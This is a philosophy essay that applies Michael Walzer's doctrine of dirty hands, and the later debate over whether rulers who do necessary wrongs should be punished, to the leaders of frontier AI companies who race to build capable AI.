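# Should AI leaders who race out of necessity accept punishment? Walzer's demand on dirty-handed rulers applied to AI executives

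## What did Walzer demand of rulers with dirty hands?

In political philosophy, a person has dirty hands when he does a real moral wrong because it was, all things considered, the right thing to do. Philosophers usually have presidents and generals in mind, but the idea also bears on frontier AI leaders, the people with deciding power at the companies that build the most capable AI models, because some of them say the technology they are building is dangerous. A leader who races develops more capable AI faster than he thinks safe, to keep up with or stay ahead of rivals. The usual defence is that racing is necessary because stopping or slowing alone would let less careful actors lead, which would be worse. That may be true, and if it is, racing was the best choice open to him. He may still have wronged people, though, and if he did, there is the further question of what he owes.

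Most later writers on dirty hands start from *Political Action* (1973), by the American political theorist Michael Walzer. He held that a ruler can do exactly what he ought to do and still be guilty of a crime. Such a ruler should accept a "determinate penalty", meaning a punishment of fixed size that comes to an end.

The phrase "dirty hands" comes from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre, whose Communist leader Hoederer says he has plunged his hands in filth and blood, and asks whether anyone can govern innocently. Walzer thought no one could, and his article joined a debate among philosophers. Thomas Nagel had suggested that a person who must choose between upholding an important moral principle and averting a looming disaster might do wrong either way. Richard Brandt and R. M. Hare, who both ultimately judged conduct by its consequences, held that someone who thinks carefully enough can always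 find a right answer. *50 Years of Dirty Hands* (Nick and de Wijze, 2023) traces the most famous example in Walzer's article to the Algerian War of 1954 to 1962. Walzer told de Wijze that philosophers had made torture too easy a question, whether they forbade it absolutely or weighed its harms and benefits.

### Two politicians who do right and are guilty

In Walzer's opening case, a decent man is running in an election that he ought to win. To win, he must make a deal with a dishonest ward boss, a local politician who can deliver votes and wants the contracts for building schools over the next four years in return. The candidate doesn't even want to think about it. Walzer finds this reluctance uninteresting if it is only squeamishness, but the candidate may have reasons for it. He may know that some people support him because they believe he would never make such a deal, suspect that he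 is tempted for the sake of his own career, or simply think the deal dishonest. His supporters, if they care about the election, hope he makes it anyway, and they want him in particular to make it because he has these scruples. Afterwards he will feel guilty, which for Walzer means believing that he is guilty, not just feeling bad.

Walzer adds a grimmer case, since readers may be too used to political deals to worry much about that one. A politician wins office on a pledge to end a long colonial war that he has always opposed. He goes straight to the colonial capital to negotiate with the rebels and arrives during a terrorist campaign. His first decision is whether to authorise the torture of a captured rebel leader who knows, or probably knows, where several bombs are hidden in apartment buildings, due to explode within twenty-four hours. He believes that torture is always abominable, and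 said so angrily during his campaign, but he gives the order for the sake of the people who might otherwise die. Walzer holds that he has done what his office required and has also committed a moral crime.

Walzer also thinks the leader's guilt matters to voters, who want someone who will do the terrible thing when it is necessary and who knows that it is terrible. A leader who cared only about morality would have refused, and one who cared only about politics would pretend that his hands were clean. For Walzer, a leader's willingness to acknowledge his guilt and bear it is therefore the only evidence he can offer that he is neither too good nor too bad for politics.

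Both men chose a life in which such decisions come up, and Walzer limits his argument to people like them. He thinks everyone else probably has a right to avoid positions in which they might have to do terrible things. A leader who has taken the job and then refuses to order the torture keeps his hands clean but fails the people he undertook to protect. Walzer repeated this in the 2023 interview with de Wijze. Nick disagrees, as she and de Wijze note in their overview. She argues that a leader who faces the choice violates some moral principle or value whatever he does.

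### Why sadness is not enough

Walzer thinks a leader who orders torture must do more than feel terrible about it. He contrasts the leader with St Augustine's melancholy soldier, who knows that his war is just and grieves over the killing. Augustine did not think the soldier did wrong, only that killing in a just war saddens a good man. The leader, however, believes that torture is wrong, as do many of the people who voted for him, so grief is not enough. In a footnote, Walzer also cites Basil the Great, a fourth-century bishop, who suggested that men whose hands were unclean from war stay away from communion for a fixed term of three years. Walzer takes this uncleanness as a kind of impurity, close to guilt but not the same.

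The utilitarians are harder to answer, because they deny that any guilt remains. In their view, a leader who weighed the consequences in good faith and chose the best option did right. Moral rules are guidelines that sum up past calculations, so overriding one in a hard case is no crime, and the leader might even be proud of his nerve. Walzer replies by looking at how people defend themselves when they break a rule. Following the philosopher J. L. Austin, he distinguishes people who offer a justification, and so deny that they were at fault, from people who offer an excuse, which means admitting the fault and explaining why they could not help it.

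Walzer finds both an excuse and a justification in one line of *Hamlet*, "I must be cruel only to be kind." The first half is an excuse, since Hamlet admits the cruelty but says he has no choice. The second half is a justification, since he expects kindness to come of it, though not one complete enough for him to deny that he was cruel. An AI leader who says "we have to build it, or worse people will" is speaking in much the same way, and it matters whether he recognizes the first half as an admission. For Walzer, a moral rule still stands after someone has overridden it. Philosophers now call the guilt or debt that survives a justified wrong a "moral remainder."

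Hare accepted the guilty feelings but explained them by their usefulness, since a man who felt nothing when he broke a moral rule would break rules too readily. Walzer objects that someone who accepts this explanation will tend to stop feeling guilty, because he no longer has any reason to think he is guilty. Walzer also objects that if the man still feels guilty, then by the utilitarian's own account he is innocent and suffering, and other people ought to help him stop feeling that way.

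The example of a firing squad shows the difference. Those in charge sometimes load a few of the rifles with blanks, so that no member of the squad knows whether he fired a lethal shot. If the execution is not wrong, this is a kindness, because it spares innocent men a feeling of guilt they have no reason to have. But suppose one of them believes that capital punishment is wrong, or that the prisoner is innocent, and takes part anyway for some overriding reason. If he holds that belief seriously, he knows that he is guilty whether or not his rifle held a blank, so the blanks won't comfort him.

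This separates guilt from guilty feelings very well, but it does not prove that someone who acts for the best can be guilty, because Walzer asks his readers to share the reluctant man's belief, which a utilitarian would refuse to do. The case for Walzer's view is that people do talk and feel the way he describes. He thought philosophers might learn from that instead of only explaining it.

Walzer also denies that a good outcome can later clear the ruler of guilt. The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty had suggested that a political actor gambles, and is justified if the good he hoped for comes about and a criminal if it doesn't. Walzer writes that the ruler's victims might absolve him when they see how things turned out, but "history has no powers of absolution", and outcomes have so many causes that a good one may be luck. In his own torture case, he never says whether the prisoner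 talked or whether anyone found the bombs.

### Machiavelli, Weber and Camus

If the ruler is guilty, something presumably ought to happen to him. Walzer looks to three traditions of thought to work out what, and finds each partly right.

Machiavelli taught that a good man who wants to found or reform a republic must learn how not to be good. Romulus has to murder his brother and Numa has to lie to the people, and "when the act accuses, the result excuses". Walzer takes this to mean that the cruelty stays bad and people forget it when they praise the success. He rejects the common reading that good results make cruelty right, because then the good man would only need to learn a more roundabout way of being good. The successful prince gets power and glory. Machiavelli names no penalty for the wrong itself and gives no hint of what the prince thinks of himself.

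In "Politics as a Vocation", the sociologist Max Weber describes a politician who takes up violence knowing fully what it is, surrenders his soul to do good in the world, and suffers inwardly ever after. Walzer calls him the suffering servant, a leader whose only penalty is private anguish, in an amount he sets himself. Walzer distrusts a penalty that nobody else can check. He also objects that it never ends, because the ruler committed a particular crime rather than selling himself to the devil for good, and the people he governs are better off if he has some hope of being clean again.

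So the penalty must have definite limits, as the crime does. Once the ruler has undergone it, his hands are as clean as human hands can be. Walzer takes this view from Catholic teaching and chooses Albert Camus, a lapsed Catholic, as its modern spokesman. The heroes of Camus's play *The Just Assassins* are terrorists in Tsarist Russia who kill for the revolution and accept execution for it. They agree that they are criminals, but hold that nobody can reproach them, because they are ready to die for what they did. Their own deaths complete the act, and they die happy, unlike the suffering servant.

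Walzer admits that this sounds a little bizarre. Camus wrote in a preface that anyone whose political action goes beyond its proper limits must at least accept death, and Walzer wonders what more than death "at least" could mean. But he thinks Camus is exaggerating a sensible doctrine, and he finds it the most attractive of the three. Anyone who has to imagine a punishment that fits the crime must ask how grave the crime was and whether the ruler was crueller than he needed to be. Machiavelli's prince, once his career has begun, is limited only by prudence, and Weber's hero only by his own capacity for suffering, so neither has to go back to the moral code he set aside.

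The ruler has to go back to the moral rule he overrode because he might be wrong. Rulers override moral rules without knowing that they have found the best way to get the results they want, so they commit crimes that they "only think ought to be committed", and Walzer does not want them to do so too quickly or too often. Edward Hall (2026), in *Seductions of Power*, doubts that most of the acts rulers defend as necessary really are. High stakes keep the rule valuable in the ruler's eyes. This is partly an argument from deterrence, which is a little odd in an article that spends so many pages resisting explanations of morality by its usefulness.

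### The missing executioner

To make Camus's doctrine usable in ordinary politics, Walzer compares the assassin with someone who commits civil disobedience. A protester who breaks a law for reasons of conscience and then stands trial without complaint does what he believes he should do and takes responsibility for the violation. The assassin does the same when he accepts execution. A ruler with dirty hands could do so too, by accepting punishment or doing penance.

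Walzer himself points out that the comparison fails when it comes to who punishes. When a protester breaks the state's law for moral reasons, the state punishes him, so he only has to appear in court, where a judge and a statute will fix the sentence. But nobody punishes a ruler who breaks moral rules for reasons of state, largely because he acts in an official capacity, and he has no court to appear in. The regime that Camus's killers attacked provided their executioner, but Walzer remarks that for politicians there is rarely one "waiting in the wings".

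In *Political Violence*, the political theorist Christopher Finlay (2023) reads this passage as setting moral rules against reasons of state, so that Walzer seems to treat politics as a source of reasons outside morality. It is then fairly easy to see why a debt remains, because the ruler had a good reason to act but no moral permission. Elsewhere in the article, Walzer seems to describe a conflict within morality, between a strict prohibition and a duty to prevent harm. A critic can then say that the ruler did what morality required, and ask what is left to punish. Walzer does not choose between the two versions, but Finlay considers the second harder to understand and easier to attack.

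Walzer writes that dirty hands would be no problem if someone enforced moral rules against rulers. People would simply honour the ruler for the good he had done and also punish him for the bad, for the same reasons they punish anyone else. Walzer does not say what those reasons are, because it is not his purpose to defend any particular view of punishment. He also sees no way to establish or enforce the penalty, and he knows of no authority that could take on the task other than the priest and the confessional.

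These are large gaps in an argument that someone must be punished. Nick and de Wijze recount that Neil Levy and Tamar Meisels have since objected that punishing such a ruler would be wrong, and that Tony Coady has rejected the whole idea of dirty hands as incoherent. Even a reader who accepts that the ruler is guilty could reject punishment. In a footnote, Walzer mentions Robert Nozick's suggestion that someone who breaks a rule for good reasons may be left with a duty to make reparations. A ruler would owe these to his victims and could make them without being punished. Walzer says only that Nozick's idea is closely connected to guilt.

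Walzer's proposal, in the last paragraph of the article, is modest. He thinks there might be fewer lies in politics if people found ways to deny power and glory to the greatest liars. He expects an exception for the lucky few whose achievements make everyone forget their lies, which is Machiavelli's excuse again. He says the rest of us must make sure that Hoerderer, who lies and kills for the revolution, pays the price. He adds that we can't do this without dirtying our own hands, and that we will then owe a price too.

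### The later test of supreme emergency

In the 1973 article, Walzer writes that it is easy to get one's hands dirty in politics and "often right to do so". Even a few school-building contracts are enough to dirty them. His later writing on war sets a much stricter standard for when dirty hands are justified. *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) defends Britain's bombing of German cities, which deliberately killed civilians, but only for the early part of the Second World War, when a Nazi victory looked likely. He called that situation a supreme emergency, which requires a danger that is both imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind.

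Walzer returned to the subject in *Emergency ethics*, a 1988 lecture at the US Air Force Academy. In the version he published in 2004, he brings dirty hands under the same test and rules them out when "anything less than the ongoingness of the community" is at stake. The leader he admires there refuses to kill the innocent until the heavens are about to fall. He then kills them and becomes a moral criminal, and Walzer again compares him to Camus's assassins. The leader is still guilty, as in 1973, but neither of the politicians Walzer described then would pass the new test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* calls this a dramatic shift and points out that the hidden bombs threatened perhaps hundreds of people, far short of the devastation of a whole people or its way of life.

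Exactly what must be under threat is unclear, and Finlay finds several descriptions in Walzer's work. One is the number of people facing death or enslavement. Another is a political community's defeat and loss of independence, but critics have pointed out that almost any state losing a war could claim that. Finlay prefers a third, a threat to morality itself as a particular community practices it and passes it on.

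It is also unclear how widely the stricter test applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as Walzer's mature view of dirty hands in general. In the 2023 interview, however, de Wijze suggested that the threshold is lower in civilian life than in war. Walzer agreed, and added that "the issue is of the same sort". Nick and de Wijze attribute the difference to the vast numbers of innocent civilians whom acts of war can kill. The lower civilian threshold makes it hard to read the stricter test as a retraction of the 1973 cases. In "Dirty Hands Revisited", also published in 2023, Walzer responds to some of the criticisms of the previous fifty years and emphasises the ideas he still considers central.

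An AI leader who pleads necessity could be appealing to either threshold. A leader who says "If we stop, a reckless rival may destroy everyone" is claiming a supreme emergency and has to show that the danger is close as well as terrible. "If we stop, a somewhat less careful company will lead the market" is much more like the deal with the ward boss.

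## Why punish someone who did the right thing?

Suppose an AI leader meets whichever threshold applies. A reckless rival really was close behind, and racing was the best thing he could do. Walzer would still have him accept a penalty. The political theorist Stephen de Wijze, in *Punishing ‘Dirty Hands’* (2013), adopts the legal philosopher Antony Duff's definition of punishment as a burden that someone with authority deliberately imposes on a person for an offence, usually to express censure, or public condemnation. Philosophers call the burden hard treatment, whether it is prison, a fine or the loss of a job. Most justifications for hard treatment assume that the offender should have acted differently, which is not true of this leader.

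### The usual reasons for punishing

Walzer never said which reasons for punishing he had in mind. De Wijze found that Walzer draws on all three standard theories of punishment in the 1973 article, each at a different point.

Retributivists hold that wrongdoers deserve punishment in proportion to the wrong, whether or not any good comes of it. Walzer sounds like one when he writes that the ruler has committed a determinate crime and must pay a determinate penalty. But what people deserve usually also depends on what they knew and why they acted. A nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug because somebody mislabelled the bottle has done something bad, but most people wouldn't think she deserved to suffer for it. The dirty-handed ruler knew what he was doing, but he acted from a moral motive and chose as he should have. Anyone who punishes him for the wrong also punishes him for doing right,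 and de Wijze thinks this looks very much like punishing an innocent man.

Consequentialists justify punishment by the good it does, chiefly deterring future offences. Walzer's wish to keep the moral stakes high is an argument of this kind. But in a real case of dirty hands there is nothing to deter, because people are glad the ruler acted and would want the next ruler in his position to do the same. Walzer worried about rulers who are mistaken about the necessity, and a penalty for everyone who pleads necessity might make them think harder before acting. That is a sensible reason to have a penalty, but a poor justification to give a ruler whose necessity was real, because he would be suffering to make other rulers more careful.

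On a communicative theory, a community punishes to tell the offender that it condemns what he did, so that he will repent and not do it again. Walzer leans towards this view when he says that a ruler's suffering sometimes needs a social expression, which reinforces the sense that certain acts are wrong. But a ruler who did right can't honestly promise to act differently next time. His punishers must also tell him that they honour him, and the philosopher Neil Levy asks what punishment could express that. If a court fined the head of an AI company for racing while the government thanked him for staying ahead, most people would not know what the fine meant. Critics of communicative theories also object more generally that a community can condemn an act in words without hurting anybody.

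### Wrong without blame

Levy has made the most thorough case against Walzer's penalty. He accepts that dirty hands are real and that the ruler has done something wrong. In *Punishing the dirty* (2006), he denies only that anyone should blame the ruler for it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is to blame for what he did only if he could have done something else that would have left him free of blame.
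2. A leader with dirty hands had no such option, because he would have violated some important moral value whatever he did.
3. So he is not to blame.
4. Nobody deserves punishment unless he is to blame.
5. So he does not deserve punishment.

One reply is that the leader acted voluntarily. Nick (2025), in *Do Dirty-Handed Public Officials Owe Reparations?*, borrows an example from the philosopher Alan Wertheimer, in which a patient must choose between invasive surgery and death. Death is not an acceptable alternative, yet doctors treat her consent as voluntary and valid. Nick thinks there are similar moral reasons to call the dirty-handed official's choice voluntary, because such choices do so much to determine what kind of person he becomes. She admits that this use of "voluntary" is controversial. It also doesn't fully answer Levy, who can agree that the leader chose freely. Levy praises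 the leader for choosing the best option, and says it was not the leader's doing that the best option was a bad one.

Levy also argues against deterrence that anyone who defends the penalty by its good effects is committed to consequentialism more widely. A consistent consequentialist doesn't believe in dirty hands, because he thinks the act with the best results is right. So Walzer could defend the penalty this way only by giving up the guilt it was meant to answer. This seems too quick, because plenty of people think that consequences matter and that other things matter too. Walzer is plainly one of them, since his ruler orders the torture to save lives and is guilty anyway. He can count the good effects of a penalty in its favour, but he can't rely on them alone, because he would have no answer to a ruler who asked why he in particular should suffer for them.

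Levy thinks society should acknowledge the wrong and compensate the victims, in the name of everyone who bears responsibility. In a democracy, he thinks that includes all citizens, who elect officials knowing that the job will sometimes involve such acts. In *Politics and Morality*, the collection that contains Levy's chapter, Igor Primoratz (2007) adds that asking someone else to carry this burden might itself be a dirty act.

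De Wijze finds the remedy vague. He asks whether society would owe the tortured prisoner in Walzer's example his freedom, an apology or money. Nick describes a real case in which a state offered something similar. In July 1972 three car bombs killed nine people in Claudy, Northern Ireland. A police ombudsman reported in 2010 that the British minister responsible for Northern Ireland, a cardinal and the chief constable had conspired to cover up a Catholic priest's suspected involvement. Arresting the priest might have worsened the violence in what was already one of the worst years of the conflict, so they agreed to have him moved quietly to the Republic of Ireland. After the report, a later minister said he was profoundly sorry. The authorities refused the families a further investigation, and paid compensation only after a long legal battle, in a confidential settlement that admitted no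 liability. The families said the people they trusted had continually failed them. This was a grudging version of what Levy recommends, so it doesn't refute him, but it suggests that a society may do very little in everyone's name when no particular person has to answer for the wrong.

Tamar Meisels, a political theorist, is blunter than Levy. De Wijze quotes her as saying that punishing a leader who acts in good faith and with proper caution is no irony or paradox but "simply wrong." Such a leader already risks his career and reputation, and she thinks punishing him as well would be like punishing the innocent.

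Meisels also argues that a leader who resorts to torture under very restricted conditions may have an excuse rather than a justification. An excused leader did something wrong, but others should not hold it against him. Tony Coady, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dirty hands, objects that this makes the subject much less interesting. Treating the act as excused does remove the puzzle of how it can be both justified and wrong. An AI leader who believes that racing was right, and not just forgivable, might not welcome the excuse.

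### Being guilty and feeling guilty

Levy and Meisels both think the leader has done something wrong, but the philosopher Kai Nielsen did not. In his chapter of the same collection, he dismissed all talk of doing wrong in order to do right as "paradox-mongering". He held that a leader who faces two evils should choose the lesser, and is not guilty of anything if he does. The leader will probably feel guilty, because he has done something that would be terrible in almost any other circumstances, but Nielsen held that this feeling does not make him guilty.

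Walzer's replies to the utilitarians work less well against Nielsen, who was not defending utilitarianism. He called himself a weak consequentialist, meaning that he thought consequences could matter for any kind of act, so no act is forbidden in all circumstances. Someone can believe this and still care about rights and promises for their own sake. Nielsen also didn't have to explain guilty feelings by their usefulness, which was the weak point in Hare's account.

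Linda Eggert (2023), in *Dirty Hands Defended*, argues that we should judge an act by more than whether it was the best one available. The people the leader harmed had a right not to be harmed, which they had neither waived nor forfeited, and they keep that right even if he had good reasons. Suppose an AI company releases a system earlier than its leader thinks safe, and the system injures someone. The injured person did not agree to that risk just by living in a world with reckless companies. Eggert concludes that a leader who acted permissibly may still have a duty to put things right.

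This is a good answer to Nielsen, but it does not show that the leader should be punished. Eggert describes an obligation to the victims, which the leader could meet by making amends, as Nozick suggested, without anyone punishing him.

### Who may do the punishing?

Coady's objections concern the people who would impose the penalty. Levy and several other philosophers believe that democratic leaders act with their citizens' authorisation, so citizens share the taint. If so, the public enjoys the safety that the leader's misdeed secured and then singles out one person to shame for it, which Coady calls "massively hypocritical".

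He does not himself believe that all citizens are implicated. Some think the leader should never have done it, and others think it wasn't wrong in the first place. Coady compares the leader to a debt collector, whose client has not authorised him to torture people even if torture turns out to be the only way to get the money. The charge of hypocrisy therefore depends on who authorised what. It is fair against voters who wanted the prisoner tortured and now want the leader disgraced. People who opposed the torture could punish him without hypocrisy, and so could people whom nobody consulted, which would include many of those whom an AI company puts at risk. Even when a whole public shares the guilt, the natural conclusion is that more people should be punished, and it would be strange to conclude instead that the man who gave the order should escape punishment.

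Coady's other objection starts from Walzer's closing remark that the people who punish the ruler dirty their own hands and must bear a penalty too. Walzer doesn't explain why. Coady presumes it is because the ruler acted rightly and so doesn't deserve punishment. But then punishing him is both right and wrong, and someone must penalize the punishers. Whoever does that must be penalized in turn, and so on without end.

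Leo Zaibert (2023), in *The Non-Political Foundations of the Problem of Dirty Hands*, offers a different explanation, that punishment is always a case of dirty hands. Punishing someone means trying to make him suffer, and some of the badness of doing that remains even when the punishment is justified. But if dirty hands call for punishment, every punisher needs punishing in turn, a regress that Zaibert calls "formidable" and leaves unsolved. De Wijze (2018), in *Punishing “Dirty Hands”*, an essay on an earlier book of Zaibert's, also leaves it unsolved. He worries that the regress would give everyone in a democracy permanently dirty hands, and that the phrase would then stop meaning much. He suggests that there must be a threshold, and that someone who imposes a trivial punishment keeps his innocence.

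The regress is probably less damaging than it looks. If Zaibert is right, it also arises when a judge sends a murderer to prison, and few people would close the courts because of it. A threshold like de Wijze's might also end it quite soon, since a community that fines a leader does him a much smaller wrong than the one he committed, and whatever it owes for that would be smaller still. If instead Coady is right that the problem is punishing someone who doesn't deserve it, the regress adds little to Levy's objection, because the people who punish the leader would have nothing to atone for once someone showed that he deserved his penalty.

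### De Wijze's case for punishing anyway

De Wijze agrees with Levy that the standard theories of punishment don't fit cases of dirty hands. Levy concludes that nobody should punish the dirty-handed, but de Wijze looks for other reasons to punish them.

One reason de Wijze offers is catharsis. A leader who has ordered torture needs a way to become clean again, and a public penalty lets him atone in front of the community he acted for. De Wijze adapts the idea from Stephen Garvey, who wrote about ordinary offenders in an ideal community. Garvey's offender repents, apologises, makes reparation and does penance, after which the victim forgives him and he returns to good standing. De Wijze thinks a leader must atone publicly because he did the wrong in a public role. By doing penance, the leader also acknowledges to the victim that the act violated the victim's rights, however necessary it was.

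Treating punishment as penance suits Walzer's hope that the ruler might have clean hands again, but it works only if the leader is willing. A fine won't cleanse a leader who thinks he has nothing to atone for. De Wijze describes the punishment as a form of therapy, and people are normally free to refuse therapy. It is also unclear what penance would add for a leader who had already repented, apologised and made reparation.

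De Wijze next turns to the victim, following the philosopher Raimond Gaita, who holds that an evil act spreads from the person who did it to the person who suffered it. A wrongdoer who feels real remorse understands what the victim was worth. De Wijze thinks a leader best shows this understanding by accepting punishment, even when the victim had been trying to kill people. He thinks leaders are especially likely to lack this understanding because they can easily tell themselves that they had no choice, or that the victims brought it on themselves. He has in mind revolutionaries who set out to relieve suffering and went on to commit terrible crimes. An AI leader who thinks mostly about the people his technology will help could similarly fail to understand the worth of the people it endangers.

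It doesn't follow that punishment is the best way to recognise them. A leader could also tell his victims the truth or compensate them, and de Wijze does not show that they would rather see him punished. Nick complains that writers on dirty hands concentrate on the perpetrator and give the victims a few sentences. The Claudy families wanted a further investigation and wanted those responsible to repair the harm.

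De Wijze's last argument disputes Levy's claim that nobody deserves punishment unless he is to blame. Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel a regret that a bystander would not, which Williams called agent-regret, and people would think less of him if he didn't. Oedipus did not know that he was killing his father or marrying his mother, but he blinded himself and went into exile when he found out. De Wijze concludes that people can be responsible for terrible things they caused unintentionally, and that they may have to suffer for them. If so, a leader can't escape punishment by showing that he had no better option.

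Nobody thinks a court should punish the lorry driver, and Oedipus punished himself. Both cases involve accident or ignorance, while Walzer's ruler gives his order on purpose. Nick draws a more modest conclusion from a similar case. A man walking carefully along the pavement stumbles and knocks someone over. He did nothing wrong, but he should be the first to help the other person up. In the same way, a blameless official may owe repair to the people he harmed. De Wijze himself seems to have been unsure about blame. In 2013 he allowed that punishment might be needed even where blame was not appropriate, but in 2018 he wrote that responsibility and blameworthiness go together in cases of dirty hands.

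These arguments better explain why a decent leader might accept a penalty, or even ask for one, than why anyone else may force one on him. That still gives some support to Walzer, whose model was an assassin who goes willingly to his execution. But Levy's objection still applies to punishing a leader who had no blameless option and does not volunteer for punishment.

### Leaders who chose to be there

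Whether a leader had a blameless option depends on how far back one looks. A driver who has fallen asleep at the wheel can't avoid the crash, but he could have stayed off the road when he felt tired. Garrett Cullity uses this point in another chapter of the collection, which Primoratz summarises. If someone has to break a moral rule because of a predicament that wasn't his fault, he can justify himself to the people he harms. He should regret what he did, but he hasn't wronged them. If the predicament was his fault, he can justify only the last step, not the earlier acts that left him without a better choice, so he has wronged the people he harms and should feel remorse.

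A leader of this second kind could have avoided blame, contrary to Levy's argument. He is also not much like the innocent person in Meisels's comparison. Even Nielsen could agree that he is guilty of something, since a man can be right to choose the lesser evil and still be at fault for putting himself in a position where he had to choose it.

Walzer's politicians chose their way of life, and Nick points out that officials take their jobs knowing that hard choices will come. But a person can choose a position without being at fault for choosing it. Zaibert is not persuaded that politicians choose their dilemmas just by going into politics. He thinks their reasons for entering matter. People have a duty not to put themselves, without good reason, where they will be forced to do terrible things. But if they can prevent something worse by going, they may have something more like a duty to go.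 Walzer's second politician took office to end a colonial war and found the bombs already planted, so Levy's objection still applies to him.

It is harder to say whether Levy's argument holds for an AI leader. If he founded a company to build something he already thought dangerous, he helped create the pressure he now complains of, because his company is one of the rivals the others fear. He will probably reply that he had to enter the race, as he has to stay in it, because somebody worse would otherwise have led it. If this was true at the time, and he had examined it as carefully as such a step deserves, Levy's argument also covers his decision to enter. He would not deserve punishment, though he might still owe repair to anyone he harmed. If he entered mainly because he wanted to win, or never seriously asked whether he was needed, he could have avoided blame, and being trapped later would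 not excuse him.

An AI leader also keeps making choices after he enters the race. Coady points out that philosophers tend to describe a leader's circumstances as if he could do nothing to change them. He imagines a politician who inherits an unjust war and has to continue it for a while to end it well. Afterwards she should change the policies and rethink the alliances that led to the war, so that nobody has to make the same choice again. Without such efforts, Coady thinks, a leader's appeal to necessity should "ring hollow". If an AI leader pleaded necessity year after year but did nothing to bring about rules that would slow his rivals as well as himself, he would have passed up a better option each year, and he could no longer say that he had no way to avoid blame.

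## Is the penalty anything more than a symbol?

Walzer could not say who would punish a leader who deserved it, so a critic can fairly ask whether he was describing a punishment or only the idea of one. In his reading of Camus, the executioner sets the moral stakes and maintains the value of the rule the assassins broke. Walzer thought that without an executioner, the rest of us would have to do both, probably only through "philosophic reiteration and political activity."

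Philosophic reiteration is a weak threat, since a ruler who has ordered torture loses nothing when a professor repeats that torture is wrong. Political activity could be a stronger one, because voters can remove a ruler and legislators can investigate him. But Walzer's only suggestion is to deny power and glory to the greatest liars, and he does not say how. The political theorist Demetris Tillyris (2015), in *‘Learning how not to be good’*, complains that the standard writers on dirty hands never discuss what the punishment might be. He finds it hard to imagine a meaningful one other than loss of office.

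Walzer claimed only that Camus's view makes people imagine a punishment, but the ruler can carry on as before while they imagine it.

### A price that the leader sets himself

Walzer's objection to Weber's suffering servant shows why he should want more than this. The servant tells everyone that they cannot know how much he suffers for his duty. Walzer agrees, because the man "himself fixes the price he pays." He suspects such people of masochism or hypocrisy, and admits that the suspicion is often, though not always, wrong. Even a sincere servant is dangerous if he can bear a great deal, because his crimes would be limited by his own capacity for suffering rather than, as Walzer wants, by everyone else's.

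Suffering also tends to fade. Tillyris follows Walzer's candidate, whom he calls Ned, past the election the ward boss helped him win. Ned must decide whether to hand over the school contracts, and later whether to make a similar deal at the next election, when he will have an office to lose. Each deal will probably trouble him less than the one before, so if anguish were the penalty, the most practised offenders would be punished least.

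Walzer says that a ruler's suffering sometimes needs a social expression, but a public show of anguish is not enough, because the leader chooses the occasion and the words, and nobody can check what he feels. If voters like leaders with scruples, as Walzer believed, a man who cares only about politics might do better to pretend that his dirty hands torment him than to pretend that they are clean. Tillyris adds, following the philosopher János Kis, that politicians make their public statements in a continuous struggle for power, where rivals may use a sincere confession against them. A leader who confesses anyway may be unusually honest, or he may expect the confession to help him.

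A public apology is a little better than a display of anguish, because listeners can check whether the leader says what he did and to whom. But he has still chosen his own penalty, and it may be very light.

### Must a good leader suffer?

Tillyris (2019), in *Dirty Hands and Suffering*, denies that a good leader has to feel anguish. Most writers on dirty hands assume that he will and should, an assumption Tillyris, following Derek Edyvane, calls the "no pain, no gain" hypothesis. His first counterexample is Sartre's Hoederer. Tillyris thinks Walzer was wrong to suspect Hoederer of being a suffering servant. Hoederer says calmly that he lies when he must, and he chose politics knowing what it involved. He has what the philosopher Stuart Hampshire called guilty knowledge. Hoederer expects most of his choices to be between evils and recognises the harm they do, but he does not torment himself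 about them.

Someone who expects dirty-handed leaders to feel anguish could reply that Hoederer must be hiding his pain, perhaps even from himself. Tillyris answers that this treats inner conflict as a malfunction that hurts like an illness. He traces the idea to Plato, who thought a healthy soul was undivided. He contrasts it with a view Hampshire found in Heraclitus, that conflict is normal and even a source of vitality. Tillyris thinks no evidence could show which view of the soul is right. Philosophers may find moral conflict painful, but that proves little about people who govern.

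It does seem possible to take a wrong seriously without agonising over it. Tillyris's other main example, Winston Churchill, is less convincing. Tillyris presents him as a leader who understood the moral cost of bombing German cities but did not anguish over it, and who wrote of "the inward excitement which comes from a prolonged balancing of terrible things". But in a footnote Tillyris quotes Alex Bellamy, who found no sign that Churchill had moral concerns about the bombing when the campaign began. It can be hard for others to tell whether a leader has calmly accepted a moral cost or never noticed it.

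Tillyris connects the demand for anguish with what the historian Tony Judt called the "cult of contrition", in which the public expects leaders to have and display the right feelings. Tillyris thinks this expectation grows out of cynicism about politics, makes that cynicism worse, and applies the standards of private life to leaders. The expectation also makes remorse less informative, because leaders who know about it can learn to show remorse.

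Tillyris still wants leaders to acknowledge the harm their choices do. He rejects both Walzer's cleansing penalty and Weber's endless anguish, but his argument about suffering is much stronger against Weber than against Walzer. A penalty set by other people need not depend on how the leader feels, so someone like Hoederer could undergo it as well as anyone.

### Condemning without hurting

If a leader's private feelings can't be the penalty, public condemnation might be. In "The Expressive Function of Punishment", first published in 1965, the philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished condemnation from hard treatment. He described punishment as a "conventional device" for expressing resentment and disapproval (quoted in Primoratz 1989, *Punishment as Language*). A parking ticket and a criminal fine both cost money, but the ticket doesn't express condemnation, so Feinberg called it a mere penalty.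 In his vocabulary, Walzer's "penalty" is a punishment, because it is meant to confirm that the act was wrong.

In *Penal Coercion and the Apology Ritual*, Duff asks why a criminal case should not end with the verdict, since finding someone guilty already censures him. One answer he considers is that hard treatment expresses condemnation in a way both offenders and victims can understand. But he concedes that other things can express condemnation too, including symbolic punishments that impose no material burden.

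Hanna (2007), in *Say What?*, goes further and denies that condemnation ever requires punishment. Feinberg himself had compared hard treatment to conventional symbols such as champagne at celebrations and black clothes for mourning. T. M. Scanlon remarked that if expression is the aim, society could just as well "say it with flowers". Anthony Skillen objected to Feinberg that losing years of liberty is hardly neutral in the way the colour black is. Hanna accepts that some symbols may suit condemnation better than others, but thinks punishment is only one of the suitable ones.

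A purely symbolic penalty could therefore do part of what Walzer wants, which is to publicly confirm that certain acts are wrong. A solemn vote in parliament might do this as well as a prison sentence. It might even do it better, because hard treatment such as prison may hide the moral message it should carry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001) cites some critics who have this worry.

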